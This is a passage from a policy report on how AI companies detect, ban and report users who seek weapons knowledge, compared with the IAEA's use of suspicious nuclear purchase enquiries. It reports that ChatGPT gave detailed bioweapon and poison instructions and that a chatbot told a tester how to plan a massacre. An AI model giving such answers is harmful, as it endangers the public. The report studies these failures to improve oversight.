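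Anthropic still assesses nuclear risk, but treats it differently from biological risk. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties stronger protections to specified levels of model capability. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists chemical and biological weapons production, but not nuclear weapons, among the dangers for which the policy sets such thresholds. A separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers the assessment of nuclear and radiological threats. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that the company was recruiting analysts for nuclear, chemical and biological harm. Such analysts could do much that the classifier cannot, such as reading a flagged account as a whole and judging whether an engineering question fits the work the user describes. Without access to classified information, however, they would struggle to tell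 whether the NNSA's list still matched what a weapons programme would need to ask.

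## When OpenAI and Anthropic told the authorities, and when they did not

When a provider detects a dangerous conversation, nobody outside the company learns of it unless the provider reports it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported users to the police for what looked like plans to attack people. In the best-documented cases involving requests about biological weapons and poisons, however, OpenAI banned the accounts and told no authority. Its stated test for calling the police is an imminent and credible risk of harm. A weapons project in its first months does not pose an imminent risk, so a company that applies this test strictly will not report the earliest warnings it has.

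### Hundreds of requests about biological weapons

On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of ChatGPT users around the world had asked how to make and use biological weapons and poisons, and that the model had given detailed answers. According to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), OpenAI banned the accounts but did not notify the police or any other authority.

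The public learned of this largely from people who worked at the companies. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that the requests began in summer 2025, when OpenAI released its GPT-5 model, and that employees kept finding troubling answers after the release. Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of the investigation, cites current and former staff of the leading AI laboratories and places a series of disturbing exchanges in early 2026. OpenAI therefore seems to have known of at least some of these conversations months before the newspaper's readers did.

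OpenAI had recognised these requests as dangerous, so the first three of the five steps to a useful warning had succeeded. The process stopped at the fourth step, telling someone outside the company, and a better classifier would not have changed that.

Specialists in biology and counterterrorism who reviewed some of the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", according to CybersecAsia. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* reports that a reader with only high-school biology could have followed them. This is a serious finding about the content of the answers but weaker evidence of danger, because a person with accurate instructions still needs materials, equipment and practice. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, reports that experts who had looked at similar transcripts cautioned that chatbots alone do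 not make complex biological weapons easy to produce. The Decoder leaves open whether chatbots create new risks or only make existing information easier to find.

The quality of a model's answers matters for early warning because it affects how much a ban can achieve. If the model refuses, banning the account delays the planner somewhat. A ban can't undo a full and correct answer that the model has already given, and only people outside the company could still act on the threat.

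People familiar with the exchanges told the Journal that they could not tell whether the users were really trying to make weapons or were testing what the models would say, Mediafax reports. Some of the requests could realistically have been tests. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes how an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to probe a model before its release, and the chatbot told him how to plan a massacre. A company knows its own contractors, but it can't so easily recognise an academic or a journalist who tries the same thing from a private account.

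One case does not fit the testing explanation well. According to Mediafax, a user who asked how to make a poison also mentioned killing their parents. If that account is right, the user had named a method and two victims, which is closer to a threat of murder than to curiosity about toxins. The surrounding conversation might have shown that it was a bad joke or the plot of a story. But OpenAI could only guess, while a police officer could have settled the matter by visiting the user.

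According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could harm people, and that it reports conversations to law enforcement when it identifies an imminent and credible risk. A spokesperson told the Journal that the company's safeguards had become "significantly stronger". If OpenAI's reviewers found no imminent risk in any of the cases, this reasonably explains why the company did not call the police, but the cases were not necessarily harmless.

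The company could have reported them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, writes in *Risky Business* that OpenAI's biology safeguards include automated monitoring, human experts who watch for violations, and the ability to suspend accounts or, in extreme cases, contact law enforcement. The Decoder reports that OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it might help people with limited education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, since refusals would block health researchers. There is a good argument for refusing less often, but a company that does so relies more on noticing who is asking and deciding what to do about them.

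People put similar requests to Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. IBTimes UK reports that the companies largely handled them through internal reviews, account restrictions and safety controls. When Anthropic described its biological cases in September 2026, news coverage such as *Anthropic Blocks Users After Claude Is Linked to Potential Bioweapons Research* (Eastman, 2026) also emphasized blocking. Those cases are only partly comparable to OpenAI's because they involved trained scientists.

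### Users whom the companies did report

In autumn 2026 Anthropic's monitoring led to an arrest in Florida. A woman in Bonita Springs had allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company decided the threat was credible and told the local police. Prosecutors could charge her because a written threat of violence is a second-degree felony in Florida. According to the sheriff, the woman admitted using Claude like a "diary", apparently unaware that anyone at Anthropic could read it (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*).

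All five steps worked here, and quickly enough for the deputies to act, but several things made this case easier than a weapons case would be. The user named a target, so Anthropic knew which police force to call. The threat was itself a crime, so the deputies did not have to find a gun or a plan. An ordinary reader could understand what she had written, whereas a question about growing bacteria or machining a metal part might need a specialist. The case against her is still only an allegation. Someone who confides violent thoughts to a diary may not intend to act on them, and an arrest doesn't show whether she intended to.

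In a post of 30 October 2026, OpenAI said it had made over 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the post offered no breakdown by outcome or place, no figure for an earlier quarter, and no independent way to check the number. OpenAI cited two news stories as examples of referrals that made a difference. It promised to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with anonymised cases and data from the second half of 2026.

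Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, gave more detail in evidence to Britain's Southport Inquiry. The public inquiry followed a teenager's murder of three girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024, and is examining how the state deals with people fixated on violence. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* describes the 200 referrals as concerning "credible and imminent attack planning". If that is accurate, few or none of them concerned someone in the early stages of making a weapon. HeadTopics compiles other outlets' news and misdates the Tumbler Ridge shooting by a month, so its wording may be unreliable, but it matches OpenAI's stated policy.

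The inquiry also heard about more than 30 cases worldwide in which attackers had used AI as an assistant, involving eleven models and over 70 deaths. These cases support the assumption that some people planning violence use hosted models. OpenAI alone reported over 200 people in three months, several times the number of cases on the worldwide list. The referrals may have prevented a great many attacks, but more probably most of the people reported would never have carried one out. That would not make the referrals wrong, since police can check a person without arresting anyone, but a referral falls far short of establishing guilt.

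OpenAI sends far more reports about child sexual abuse material than referrals about violence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material, between January and June 2026. That is about 700 a day, compared with roughly two violence referrals a day in the following quarter. Most of this gap exists because federal law requires providers to report apparent child abuse material that they find, and because the image is itself evidence of a crime, whereas a question about a toxin usually isn't. The figures still show that a provider can send reports in bulk when a law defines what to report and a specialised body receives the reports.

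In the same six months, governments made 28 emergency requests to OpenAI for user data. The company now seems to approach the police much more often than the police approach it in an emergency. Early warning should produce this pattern, because an authority can't ask about a person it has never heard of. An Indian case shows the more usual order, in which the arrest comes before the chats are examined. According to Inc., which cites the Indian Express, police arrested a doctor who was planning to attack crowded places with a plant toxin, and officials then recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history. A referral while he was still asking questions might have helped to discover the plot.

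### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 a former student killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier for misusing its models "in furtherance of violent activities", BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports. The company had not told the police. Her messages mentioned gun violence, but OpenAI did not release them to the public or the Canadian government, so outsiders could not judge how alarming they were.

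Wilkins writes that the shooter relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the attack and that OpenAI staff knew of the conversations months beforehand. Fishman told the Southport Inquiry that in 2025 OpenAI had not identified credible and imminent planning that met its threshold. Both accounts could be true, since someone can write at length about violence without setting a date. They differ on how much a careful reader should have inferred, and settling that would require seeing the conversations.

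After the ban, she opened a second account. OpenAI told Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, about it in a letter after the shooting, and said it had recently discovered the account. The ban had split her messages between two accounts, so a reviewer who saw only the second would have had no record of the earlier ones.

In the same letter, OpenAI said that it had since revised its criteria and would refer her messages to the police if it found them today. That concession matters because it concerns a case with a known outcome, but it does not show that a referral would have prevented the shooting. Diab points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that police and mental-health professionals already knew a good deal about her, including earlier mental-health interventions and concerns about firearms, while OpenAI had only her conversations. A report from OpenAI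 might have helped the police connect those concerns with a current plan, or they might not have acted on it.

### What the companies' thresholds say

OpenAI's published test for notifying law enforcement has changed. In August 2025 the company wrote that it "may refer" a case to law enforcement if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Al-Sibai reported the wording in the magazine Futurism and described public anger at the news that OpenAI was scanning conversations at all. By April 2026 OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* said more firmly that "we notify law enforcement" when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Anthropic's approach can be seen in the Florida case, where the account of its decision mentions a credible threat but not its timing.

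| Date | Company | Test for telling the police | What the company says or did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Imminent threat of serious physical harm to others | It may refer the case | Al-Sibai |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk, even if the user does not discuss target, means or timing | It would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account | BetaKit |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others, with flexible criteria | It notifies law enforcement | OpenAI |
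| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic | Credible threat, in the Florida case | It told the local police | Wilkins |

The flexible criteria are the biggest change. OpenAI accepts that a user may pose an imminent risk without stating the target, method or timing of an attack, so its reviewers can infer imminence from the whole conversation. The company's statement about Tumbler Ridge suggests that they might interpret "imminent" broadly. The shooting came eight months after the ban, so if the same messages would qualify today, the word can cover a danger most of a year away, at least when reviewers are worried enough about the person.

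That flexibility does not obviously extend to weapons research. OpenAI developed its criteria with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement, and the first two groups also help with difficult cases. They may be very good at telling anger from intent, but a calm person who asks competent questions about pathogens gives them little to work with. Judging whether those questions together indicate work on a weapon takes a biologist, and in the nuclear case it might take someone with access to classified information. According to IBTimes UK's account of OpenAI's reply in July 2026, after the revision, the test is still imminent and credible harm.

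### Whether a test of imminence discards early warnings

The argument against the imminence test is that the earlier a warning comes, the less likely it is to pass. A request at the study stage is useful as a warning because it comes long before the harm, but the test excludes harms that are far off.

The Tumbler Ridge case supports this. In June 2025 the attack was eight months away, so a judgement that it was not imminent would have been literally correct, but the company would still have lost its chance to warn anyone. Weapons projects would usually take longer than a shooting. A state building up its abilities without having decided to make a bomb might never pose an imminent risk, as police use the word.

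Still, we can't judge how the test performs in general from one case chosen because it ended in murder. OpenAI has not said how many other accounts it banned in 2025 for similar messages. If there were hundreds and only one of their owners attacked anyone, reporting them all would have sent police to hundreds of people who were never going to do so.

The imminence requirement also helps reviewers judge credibility, because a person who has chosen a place and a date is more likely to be serious than one who speaks vaguely of revenge. A company that dropped the requirement would need other evidence of intent that does not depend on an attack being near. In a weapons case, this could be a stated wish to kill, a false explanation of the purpose, or a series of questions that moves from understanding a material to obtaining it secretly.

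Much depends on whether waiting is really an option. Let $p$ be the chance that a user has a real project, $L$ the harm that it would do, and $c$ the cost of a police visit to a user who has none. Let $q_0$ be the chance that a report today would stop the project, and $q_1$ the chance that the provider, having waited, would recognise the user again in time for a later report to stop it. Reporting now is better than waiting when

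$$p\,L\,(q_0 - q_1) > (1-p)\,c$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $p$ is 1%, that an attack is as bad as 1,000 mistaken visits, and that a report today has a 50% chance of success. If the provider could keep watching and still have a 45% chance of success later, the left side is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 0.5, measured in mistaken visits. That is less than the right side, 0.99, so the provider should wait. If the later chance is only 10%, the left side rises to 4 and the provider should report.

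A ban makes the second situation more likely, because the user leaves or comes back under another name. Banning users without telling the authorities therefore has the disadvantages of both choices.

If the company closes an account without telling the authorities, it can no longer monitor the user and hasn't helped anyone else do so. It could instead leave the account open and block only the dangerous answers, but then it would be keeping a customer under surveillance on its own authority, which raises other problems.

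The result also depends heavily on the invented values. If an attack is as bad as 10,000 mistaken visits, which is plausible for a biological weapon, reporting is better even when the later chance is 45%. But waiting is better in every version of the example if only one such user in 100,000 has a real project. Nobody knows what share of the people in the Journal's investigation had one.

### Mistakes, curiosity and overloaded police

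Diab argues for caution partly because an AI company usually has only the text a user wrote, whereas a doctor or police officer who hears something alarming can ask about the person's history. People also write a great deal to chatbots about violence that is fictional, emotional or hypothetical. He expects a legal duty to report to cause overreporting, because companies would be penalized for failing to report but not for reporting too much, and so would report whatever they were unsure about. Users would then trust the tools less, and some would stop confiding in them.

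Mistaken reports to the authorities could do lasting damage. A visit by armed officers is dangerous for somebody in a mental-health crisis, and a student whose name enters a terrorism file may struggle to get it removed. Curiosity about weapons is also common and mostly harmless. Many people look up how an attack happened after hearing about it in the news.

YouTube's head of UK public policy told the Southport Inquiry that the authorities would be "inundated" if the company reported every instance of hate speech it removed (LBC, *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*). That is plausible for hate speech, which YouTube removes in large quantities daily, but less convincing for weapons. The Journal counted hundreds of users worldwide in about a year. Even 800 in a year would be 200 a quarter, about as many as OpenAI already reports for violence. The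 number would grow if companies reported every classifier flag, but they could limit their reports to cases that a specialist had read.

Reporting a user at the study stage may also be easier on an innocent person than reporting an imminent attack. Officers have to visit a user who threatens to shoot people tomorrow. When a user seems to be in the first months of a weapons project, the evidence is weaker, but investigators have time to check quietly whether the person works in a laboratory, has ordered anything unusual or writes fiction. Many enquiries could end there without the person ever meeting a police officer.

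There are other reasons to treat weapons differently from threatened violence. The possible harm is much greater, and biology has no inspectorate that could detect the project later. A competent planner also has no reason to make threats, so a company that waits for a threat will mostly find people who are angry or careless.

For the most dangerous weapons, a reasonable compromise would be to report threats that are credible even if they are not imminent. The user who asked about a poison and mentioned killing their parents would probably qualify for reporting, but somebody who asked one question about a pathogen would not. The rocket developers in Yemen whom Anthropic found would easily qualify, although a local police force could do nothing about them. An engineer in a state nuclear programme who asked only about pumps would be missed under either rule, because the request would be hard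 to recognise as weapons work.

Lowering the threshold helps only if the recipients can use weak evidence, and Britain's experience is discouraging. Prevent, the government's programme for diverting people from terrorism, received three referrals about the Southport attacker before the murders. In a statement published as the Home Office's *The Southport Inquiry* (2026), the Home Secretary said that officials had considered each referral separately when they should have seen a cumulative risk. They had also applied unclear thresholds and turned him away because he had no fixed ideology. He later pleaded guilty to the murders and to making a biological toxin.

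### What the law requires

When the Journal published its investigation, no US federal law required AI companies to report users who asked about making weapons, according to CybersecAsia. The main exception to companies' general freedom to stay silent is the duty to report child abuse material, which does not cover pathogens, poisons or nuclear material. Separate privacy and disclosure laws govern whether a company may hand over a conversation voluntarily.

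The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would come closer. It would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, including biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, within seven days. The most serious cases would go to congressional leaders within 48 hours. As CybersecAsia describes it, the bill focuses on models' capabilities and failures. If a model gave a user accurate instructions for making a weapon, that might count as an incident, but the report would not necessarily identify the user.

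AI industry leaders have asked Congress for a different law, which would make suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. Like export controls on nuclear equipment, this would check what people buy rather than what they ask an AI model. In both cases, an order is better evidence of a weapons effort than a question, but it comes at a later stage of that effort.

State law has mostly required developers to report incidents instead of users. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, such as a model's help with a biological or nuclear weapon. Questions from someone planning such a weapon would not qualify before any harm had occurred. In October 2026 eight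 state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT helps users plan violence, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). They want courts to order changes to the product.

Courts could also impose a duty to warn. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. In September 2026, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. They allege that the company flagged the attacker's account and chose not to tell the police. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) also reports the complaint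 that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it promised. The province wants OpenAI to release the conversations and pay for rebuilding the school and for mental-health services, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*.

No court has tested any of these claims or applied such a duty to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Even if the province wins, the case might do little for early warning of weapons projects. California's rule for therapists concerns threats against reasonably identifiable victims, and someone who is still learning how to make a weapon may not have chosen a victim.

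The Canadian government first put pressure on OpenAI. Solomon summoned the company's senior staff to Ottawa in February 2026, and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation unless it changed its approach. OpenAI offered direct contacts for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan. One proposal is for an independent digital safety commission to review worrying cases before the police become involved. Diab objects that this would still depend on large-scale monitoring of private conversations. He prefers voluntary protocols that companies, police and mental-health experts work out together.

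The European Union has the broadest reporting duty already in force. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it learns of anything that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty covers past and ongoing crimes as well as likely ones, which need not be imminent. EU counterterrorism law also treats research into chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a terrorist offence when the person has a terrorist aim. A provider that suspected such an aim might therefore have to report a project still at the research stage.

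It is less certain whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service under the act, because lawmakers had in mind services that store what users post. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the act, so it accepts that the act covers at least part of its business. The act imposes no general duty to monitor, so a provider must report the suspicions it forms but does not have to search for suspicious activity.

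## Who could receive a warning: the IAEA's trade reports and the AI firms' sharing agreement

Police can visit someone who threatens a sheriff's office, but they are poorly placed to judge a foreign engineer's questions about vacuum pumps. Judging those questions takes an organisation that can compare a weak hint with other evidence about the same institute or country. The IAEA has done this with one kind of hint since 2006, when it began asking for details of suspicious attempts to buy nuclear equipment. The leading AI companies have had an information-sharing agreement since March 2025, but it mostly covers the models and attacks on them. AI companies appear to have no published procedure for sending reports to the IAEA. The agency's experience with suppliers suggests that such reports would have to go through a government.

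### The Khan network and the orders that suppliers refused

Abdul Qadeer Khan, whom many regard as the father of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, ran a smuggling network. *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2005) describes how he and associates on four continents bought and sold key weapons capabilities for more than two decades. They recruited suppliers and exploited weak export controls. One of their customers was Libya, whose secret weapons programme became public in December 2003.

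Tarvainen's *Unfair Trade* (2009) reports that several states had been following signs of undeclared activity in Libya for some time. The IAEA had also noticed weak indications but couldn't tell whether they mattered. Its safeguards looked at one state at a time, although the network operated across many. Tarvainen headed the unit the agency created to deal with this problem, so he had an interest in presenting trade analysis as the remedy, but his account of what the agency missed is frank.

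The agency set up that unit in November 2004 to gather all its information on procurement networks in one place and to look for undiscovered networks. Its secretariat also wanted the governing board to ask every member state for data on exports, refused exports and purchase enquiries, along with information from commercial suppliers. Reporting would have been voluntary, but the committee considering the idea could not agree on any recommendation. The agency has instead approached states one at a time, through an outreach programme launched in 2006. It had contacted about 20 states by the end of 2007.

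Tarvainen explains that a state with a secret programme still has to buy sensitive items on the open market, and that its attempts leave traces even when they fail. A purchase enquiry is an email, letter or telephone call asking whether a firm can supply something. If a suspicious firm declines, no goods move and customs officers see nothing, but the firm still knows who asked for what. The IAEA therefore wants these unfulfilled enquiries, which are the trade equivalent of requests that an AI model refuses.

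Suppliers usually report to their own governments, which pass the reports to the IAEA. Marinova (2014), in *Analysis of Nuclear Relevant Information on International Procurement and Industrial Activities*, writes that several member states give the agency complete, original details of enquiries to specialist suppliers in their countries. The original wording is useful because the enquiries may not properly declare what the goods are for, and a summary could omit the detail that made the supplier suspicious. The agency has agreed with the participating states to treat the material as highly confidential. Tarvainen mentions both companies and states as sources, but he describes arrangements only with states.

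### How comparing enquiries reveals a pattern

One supplier's experience shows how comparing enquiries can help. *Detecting the Barrage Approach to Illicit Procurement* (Albright, Brannan and Scheel, 2009) examines a large European maker of vacuum equipment, which gas centrifuges need to enrich uranium. In October 2006 a trading company suspected of buying for Pakistan's nuclear programme sent identical enquiries for pumps and repair kits to the manufacturer's sales agents in several countries. On the same day it sent a different list to the manufacturer's German office. Two days later, a trading company in Dubai sent this second list to the offices in Germany and Singapore.

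The Singapore office alone would have seen one unremarkable request from one firm in Dubai. But the manufacturer required its agents to forward suspicious enquiries to a central export control office, which saw that two supposedly separate companies wanted exactly the same things. It told the agents not to supply the companies and notified the authorities. Export rules often did not cover the goods, so the type of goods revealed little. The central office looked at who was asking, whether they named a final user, and how often the same request arrived elsewhere.

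Albright and colleagues report that enquiries from smuggling networks made up less than a tenth of 1% of all those the supplier received. That is rare, but far more common than the one concerning conversation in a million assumed in the earlier example of a nuclear classifier. Imagine that the export office screened enquiries exactly as accurately as the classifier in that example, catching 94.8% of the bad ones and wrongly flagging 0.1% of the good ones. If one enquiry in a thousand were illicit, the share of flags that were correct would be

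$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.948}{0.001 \times 0.948 + 0.999 \times 0.001} \approx 0.49$$

Almost half the supplier's flags would be right, compared with about 1 in 1,060 for the classifier. The supplier has this advantage before anyone examines an enquiry, because few people want what it sells.

The case is weaker as evidence of early warning. Pakistan already had a uranium enrichment programme, and the enquiries were for replacing and repairing its equipment, so they revealed a supply line rather than a new weapons effort. The comparison also took place inside one company. If three competing manufacturers each received an enquiry, it would look isolated to each of them unless someone outside collected all three.

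Project Alpha, sponsored by the British government, tried to encourage that kind of exchange. By 2013 it had worked with more than 300 firms and trade bodies and gathered data on suspicious enquiries. The Arms Control Association's *How the Private Sector Can Do More to Prevent Illicit Trade*, which draws on the project's experience, calls such enquiries potentially "hugely valuable" intelligence for governments. It says firms hesitate to share them because they worry about revealing commercial secrets and fear prosecution even where they sold nothing. The article recommends that a neutral third party collect the enquiries and remove whatever would identify the firm before passing them on.

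### Known results and weaknesses

It is hard to say how well the IAEA's programme works. Tarvainen reported in 2009 that several states were already supplying information about refused exports and unfulfilled enquiries, and Marinova described the same practice five years later, so the reporting continued. But neither says how many enquiries were reported or names a secret nuclear programme that the enquiries helped to uncover. Either confidentiality or a lack of successes could explain these omissions. There is also no total to measure against because, as Albright, Brannan and Stricker point out in *Detecting and Disrupting Illicit Nuclear Trade after A.Q. Khan*, nobody knows how many nuclear procurement operations exist.

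The voluntary system also has gaps that analysts cannot fill. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states that had 45 members in 2009, tell one another when they refuse an export so that the buyer can't just try another country. At that time the IAEA did not regularly receive this information. Governments may never hear of an enquiry about goods that are not on a control list, because the seller often doesn't have to apply for a licence. The Arms Control Association article notes that every nuclear-related case in a 2013 UN report on Iran involved at least some items that were not on the relevant UN list.

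Newer technology may have made this worse. Drones used in Ukraine contained many foreign parts that the drones' makers had bought openly. Burkhard and Faragasso (2023) use this example in *Drawing Lessons for Nuclear Export Controls and Safeguards* to argue that governments are losing track of what their own industries can make and sell, and so will be less able to identify enquiries worth sharing with the IAEA. The problem may be milder in the nuclear trade, because components for military drones are more widely available than many centrifuge parts.

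The IAEA is still trying to improve its sources. Between 2021 and 2024, a British programme supported work on analysing trade data for signs of undeclared activity. This included discussing better ways to acquire information, according to the United Kingdom National Nuclear Laboratory's *The United Kingdom Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards*. In 2026, the head of the agency's safeguards department described its working environment as more financially strained than ever, World Nuclear News' *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role* reports. The agency would therefore struggle with thousands of unsorted chat records.

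Public data can supply some of what companies and governments don't report. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, spent two years testing whether machine learning could find suspicious nuclear trade in publicly available records. In a baseline study of more than four million records, the method produced 50 new leads for people to review. NTI's *Signals in the Noise* reports that the approach helped identify twice as many potentially high-risk entities as earlier manual work, and that the US government later added at least ten of those entities to an export control list.

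Those ten listings are the most persuasive result, because a government with its own information reached a similar judgement about the same companies. They do not show that the project gave the government new information, and a company can be listed without having supplied a nuclear programme. Fifty leads are far from enough to support the project's suggestion that proliferators may one day be unable to evade detection. Still, a small team can handle one lead for every 80,000 or so records, and the searchers did not need to read private messages.

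### What the IAEA does with outside information

An IAEA trade analyst starts with a state's own declarations and checks them against other sources. Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* follows Malin Ardhammar, who compares declarations with trade statistics, industry websites and the agency's records of technical assistance to see whether quantities, dates, addresses and descriptions of facilities agree. The agency regularly looks at goods such as uranium and reactor parts, but it considers goods such as lasers and carbon fibre case by case because they have so many ordinary uses.

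When the IAEA finds a discrepancy, it can first ask the state to explain. Many discrepancies presumably have ordinary explanations, such as a wrong customs code. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the agency can inspect a facility or check its design, within the limits of the state's safeguards agreement. Where an Additional Protocol is in force, it can also ask for access to further places. After the desk work, the agency deals with the state's government at every step.

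Outside information can also change routine inspections without anyone accusing the state of wrongdoing. Ardhammar, Ayache and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Information On Nuclear-Related Trade, Industrial Capabilities And Technical Assistance*, explain that trade analysis is used to estimate how long a state would need to complete each route to weapons material. Those estimates influence how often the agency inspects and what it looks at. If the agency learns that a state can make a component it thought the state would have to import, the estimated time shrinks and inspections may become more frequent.

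The IAEA would find a chat record harder to use than a purchase enquiry. An enquiry specifies an item and usually a quantity, and the sender has to provide a way to reply. The agency can check whether any declared plant in the country uses that item. A question to an AI model may not mention an item, and the person asking may want only an answer. The agency would also have less to compare the question with, since states do not declare what their engineers ask. A government shown the transcript could call it a forgery or a student's exercise, and the IAEA would have no seal or sample to settle the dispute.

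Chats about the fuel cycle would be the most useful to the IAEA, at least in states with an Additional Protocol. Chats showing that an undeclared institute was studying enrichment would conflict with the state's declaration of its research. Equally alarming chats about the mechanics of a bomb might give the agency much less to ask about, because the declarations do not cover such work.

Chat records could give an earlier warning than supplier enquiries, because an engineer might question a model months or years before the first enquiry reaches a supplier. They can also reveal what a purchase is for. A buyer has good reason to give a supplier a false purpose but may tell an AI model the real one, as the Moscow procurement manager in Anthropic's 2026 report did when describing purchases to a superior.

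Even a weak hint of this kind can be worth having if someone can combine it with an enquiry. Take an institute for which the odds of a secret programme are 1 to 1,000. Suppose its staff's chats are ten times as likely if there is a programme as if there is not, and a purchase enquiry is 50 times as likely. If the two pieces of evidence are independent in both cases, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{1000} \times 10 \times 50 = \frac{1}{2}$$

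That is a chance of one in three, which would justify further questions. The enquiry alone would give about one in 21 and the chats alone about one in 101. These figures are made up, and treating the enquiry and the chats as independent is generous, since a harmless civilian project might explain both. But the calculation shows why it matters whether anyone has both the supplier's report and the chats. At present the report may be with the IAEA or a national export office while the chats are on an AI company's servers.

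### What the AI companies share with one another

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association whose nuclear workshops were described earlier, signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first stage. It did not include xAI, the developer of Grok, or any Chinese developer.

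The agreement lets members share three kinds of information. The first is weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards. The second is threats, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them. The third is worrying capabilities, such as a model becoming better at tasks relevant to nuclear or biological weapons.

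After a year, the members had shared information in all three categories. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, mentions collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The members also developed guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve good or bad purposes. The forum credits the exchange with real improvements at its member firms. That is plausible, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, but the update includes no counts and no example of a dangerous user whom the firms found together. The forum has a separate nuclear workstream, but the update mentions no comparable guidance for nuclear requests.

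It is unclear whether a company may pass on data about a particular account. The examples of threats include "potential threat actors", and Meserole (2026), the forum's director, told the US House of Representatives in June that the private channel carries threat intelligence. A member could probably warn the others about a group that was attacking its safeguards. But the definition of a threat concerns attacks on a model, and a user who asks how to hide an enrichment plant, but does not try to manipulate the model, does not obviously fit it. The forum's public descriptions do not mention names, email addresses or conversations.

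The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists permitted uses of shared information. These include improving safeguards, testing models and profiling those who threaten them, all to make AI safer and more secure. The list does not include reporting a suspected weapons planner to a government. A company that learned of such a person through the forum might therefore need permission from the company that supplied the information before it could alert anyone.

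The restriction is a problem for early warning. When a person uses several companies' models, each company has only part of the record, and the pattern may appear only when the companies compare their records.

There are decent reasons not to share the names of suspected users. If one company wrongly suspected a reactor engineer and sent the engineer's name to five others, the engineer could lose access to most of the leading models at once. Six competitors exchanging customer data would also interest antitrust and privacy regulators. Project Alpha's idea of a neutral third party might help, although it was meant to protect the firm that received the enquiry, and an AI scheme would have to protect the user. A trusted body could hold coded account details and alert the companies only when two of them had separately flagged the same person. This would reveal less than sending every suspicion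 to every member, but somebody would have to keep the codes secure.

### Sharing is not reporting

The forum's May brief distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Companies share information continuously and in several directions because they trust one another not to misuse it. In incident reporting, a company notifies a designated authority after a specific event that meets a definition, usually because a law requires it. The forum wants to keep the two separate because companies would say less in a voluntary exchange if any remark could trigger a legal duty.

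The forum mostly favors voluntary reporting of near misses and "concerning" signals, because a broad duty to report them would make the serious cases harder to spot. That is sensible for faults in a model. By the same reasoning, reporting a suspicious series of questions from a possible weapons planner would also be voluntary, because the questions are an early signal. But the forum's existing voluntary channel covers information about models rather than their users.

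The forum's members would also need someone to send a warning to. The forum warns that being able to receive reports is different from being able to act on them, and it recommends building both abilities at the same time. In February 2026 it planned to set up channels with governments "as needed", and in May it was still exploring the idea, but it did not mention the IAEA either time.

### When the user is abroad, or works for the government

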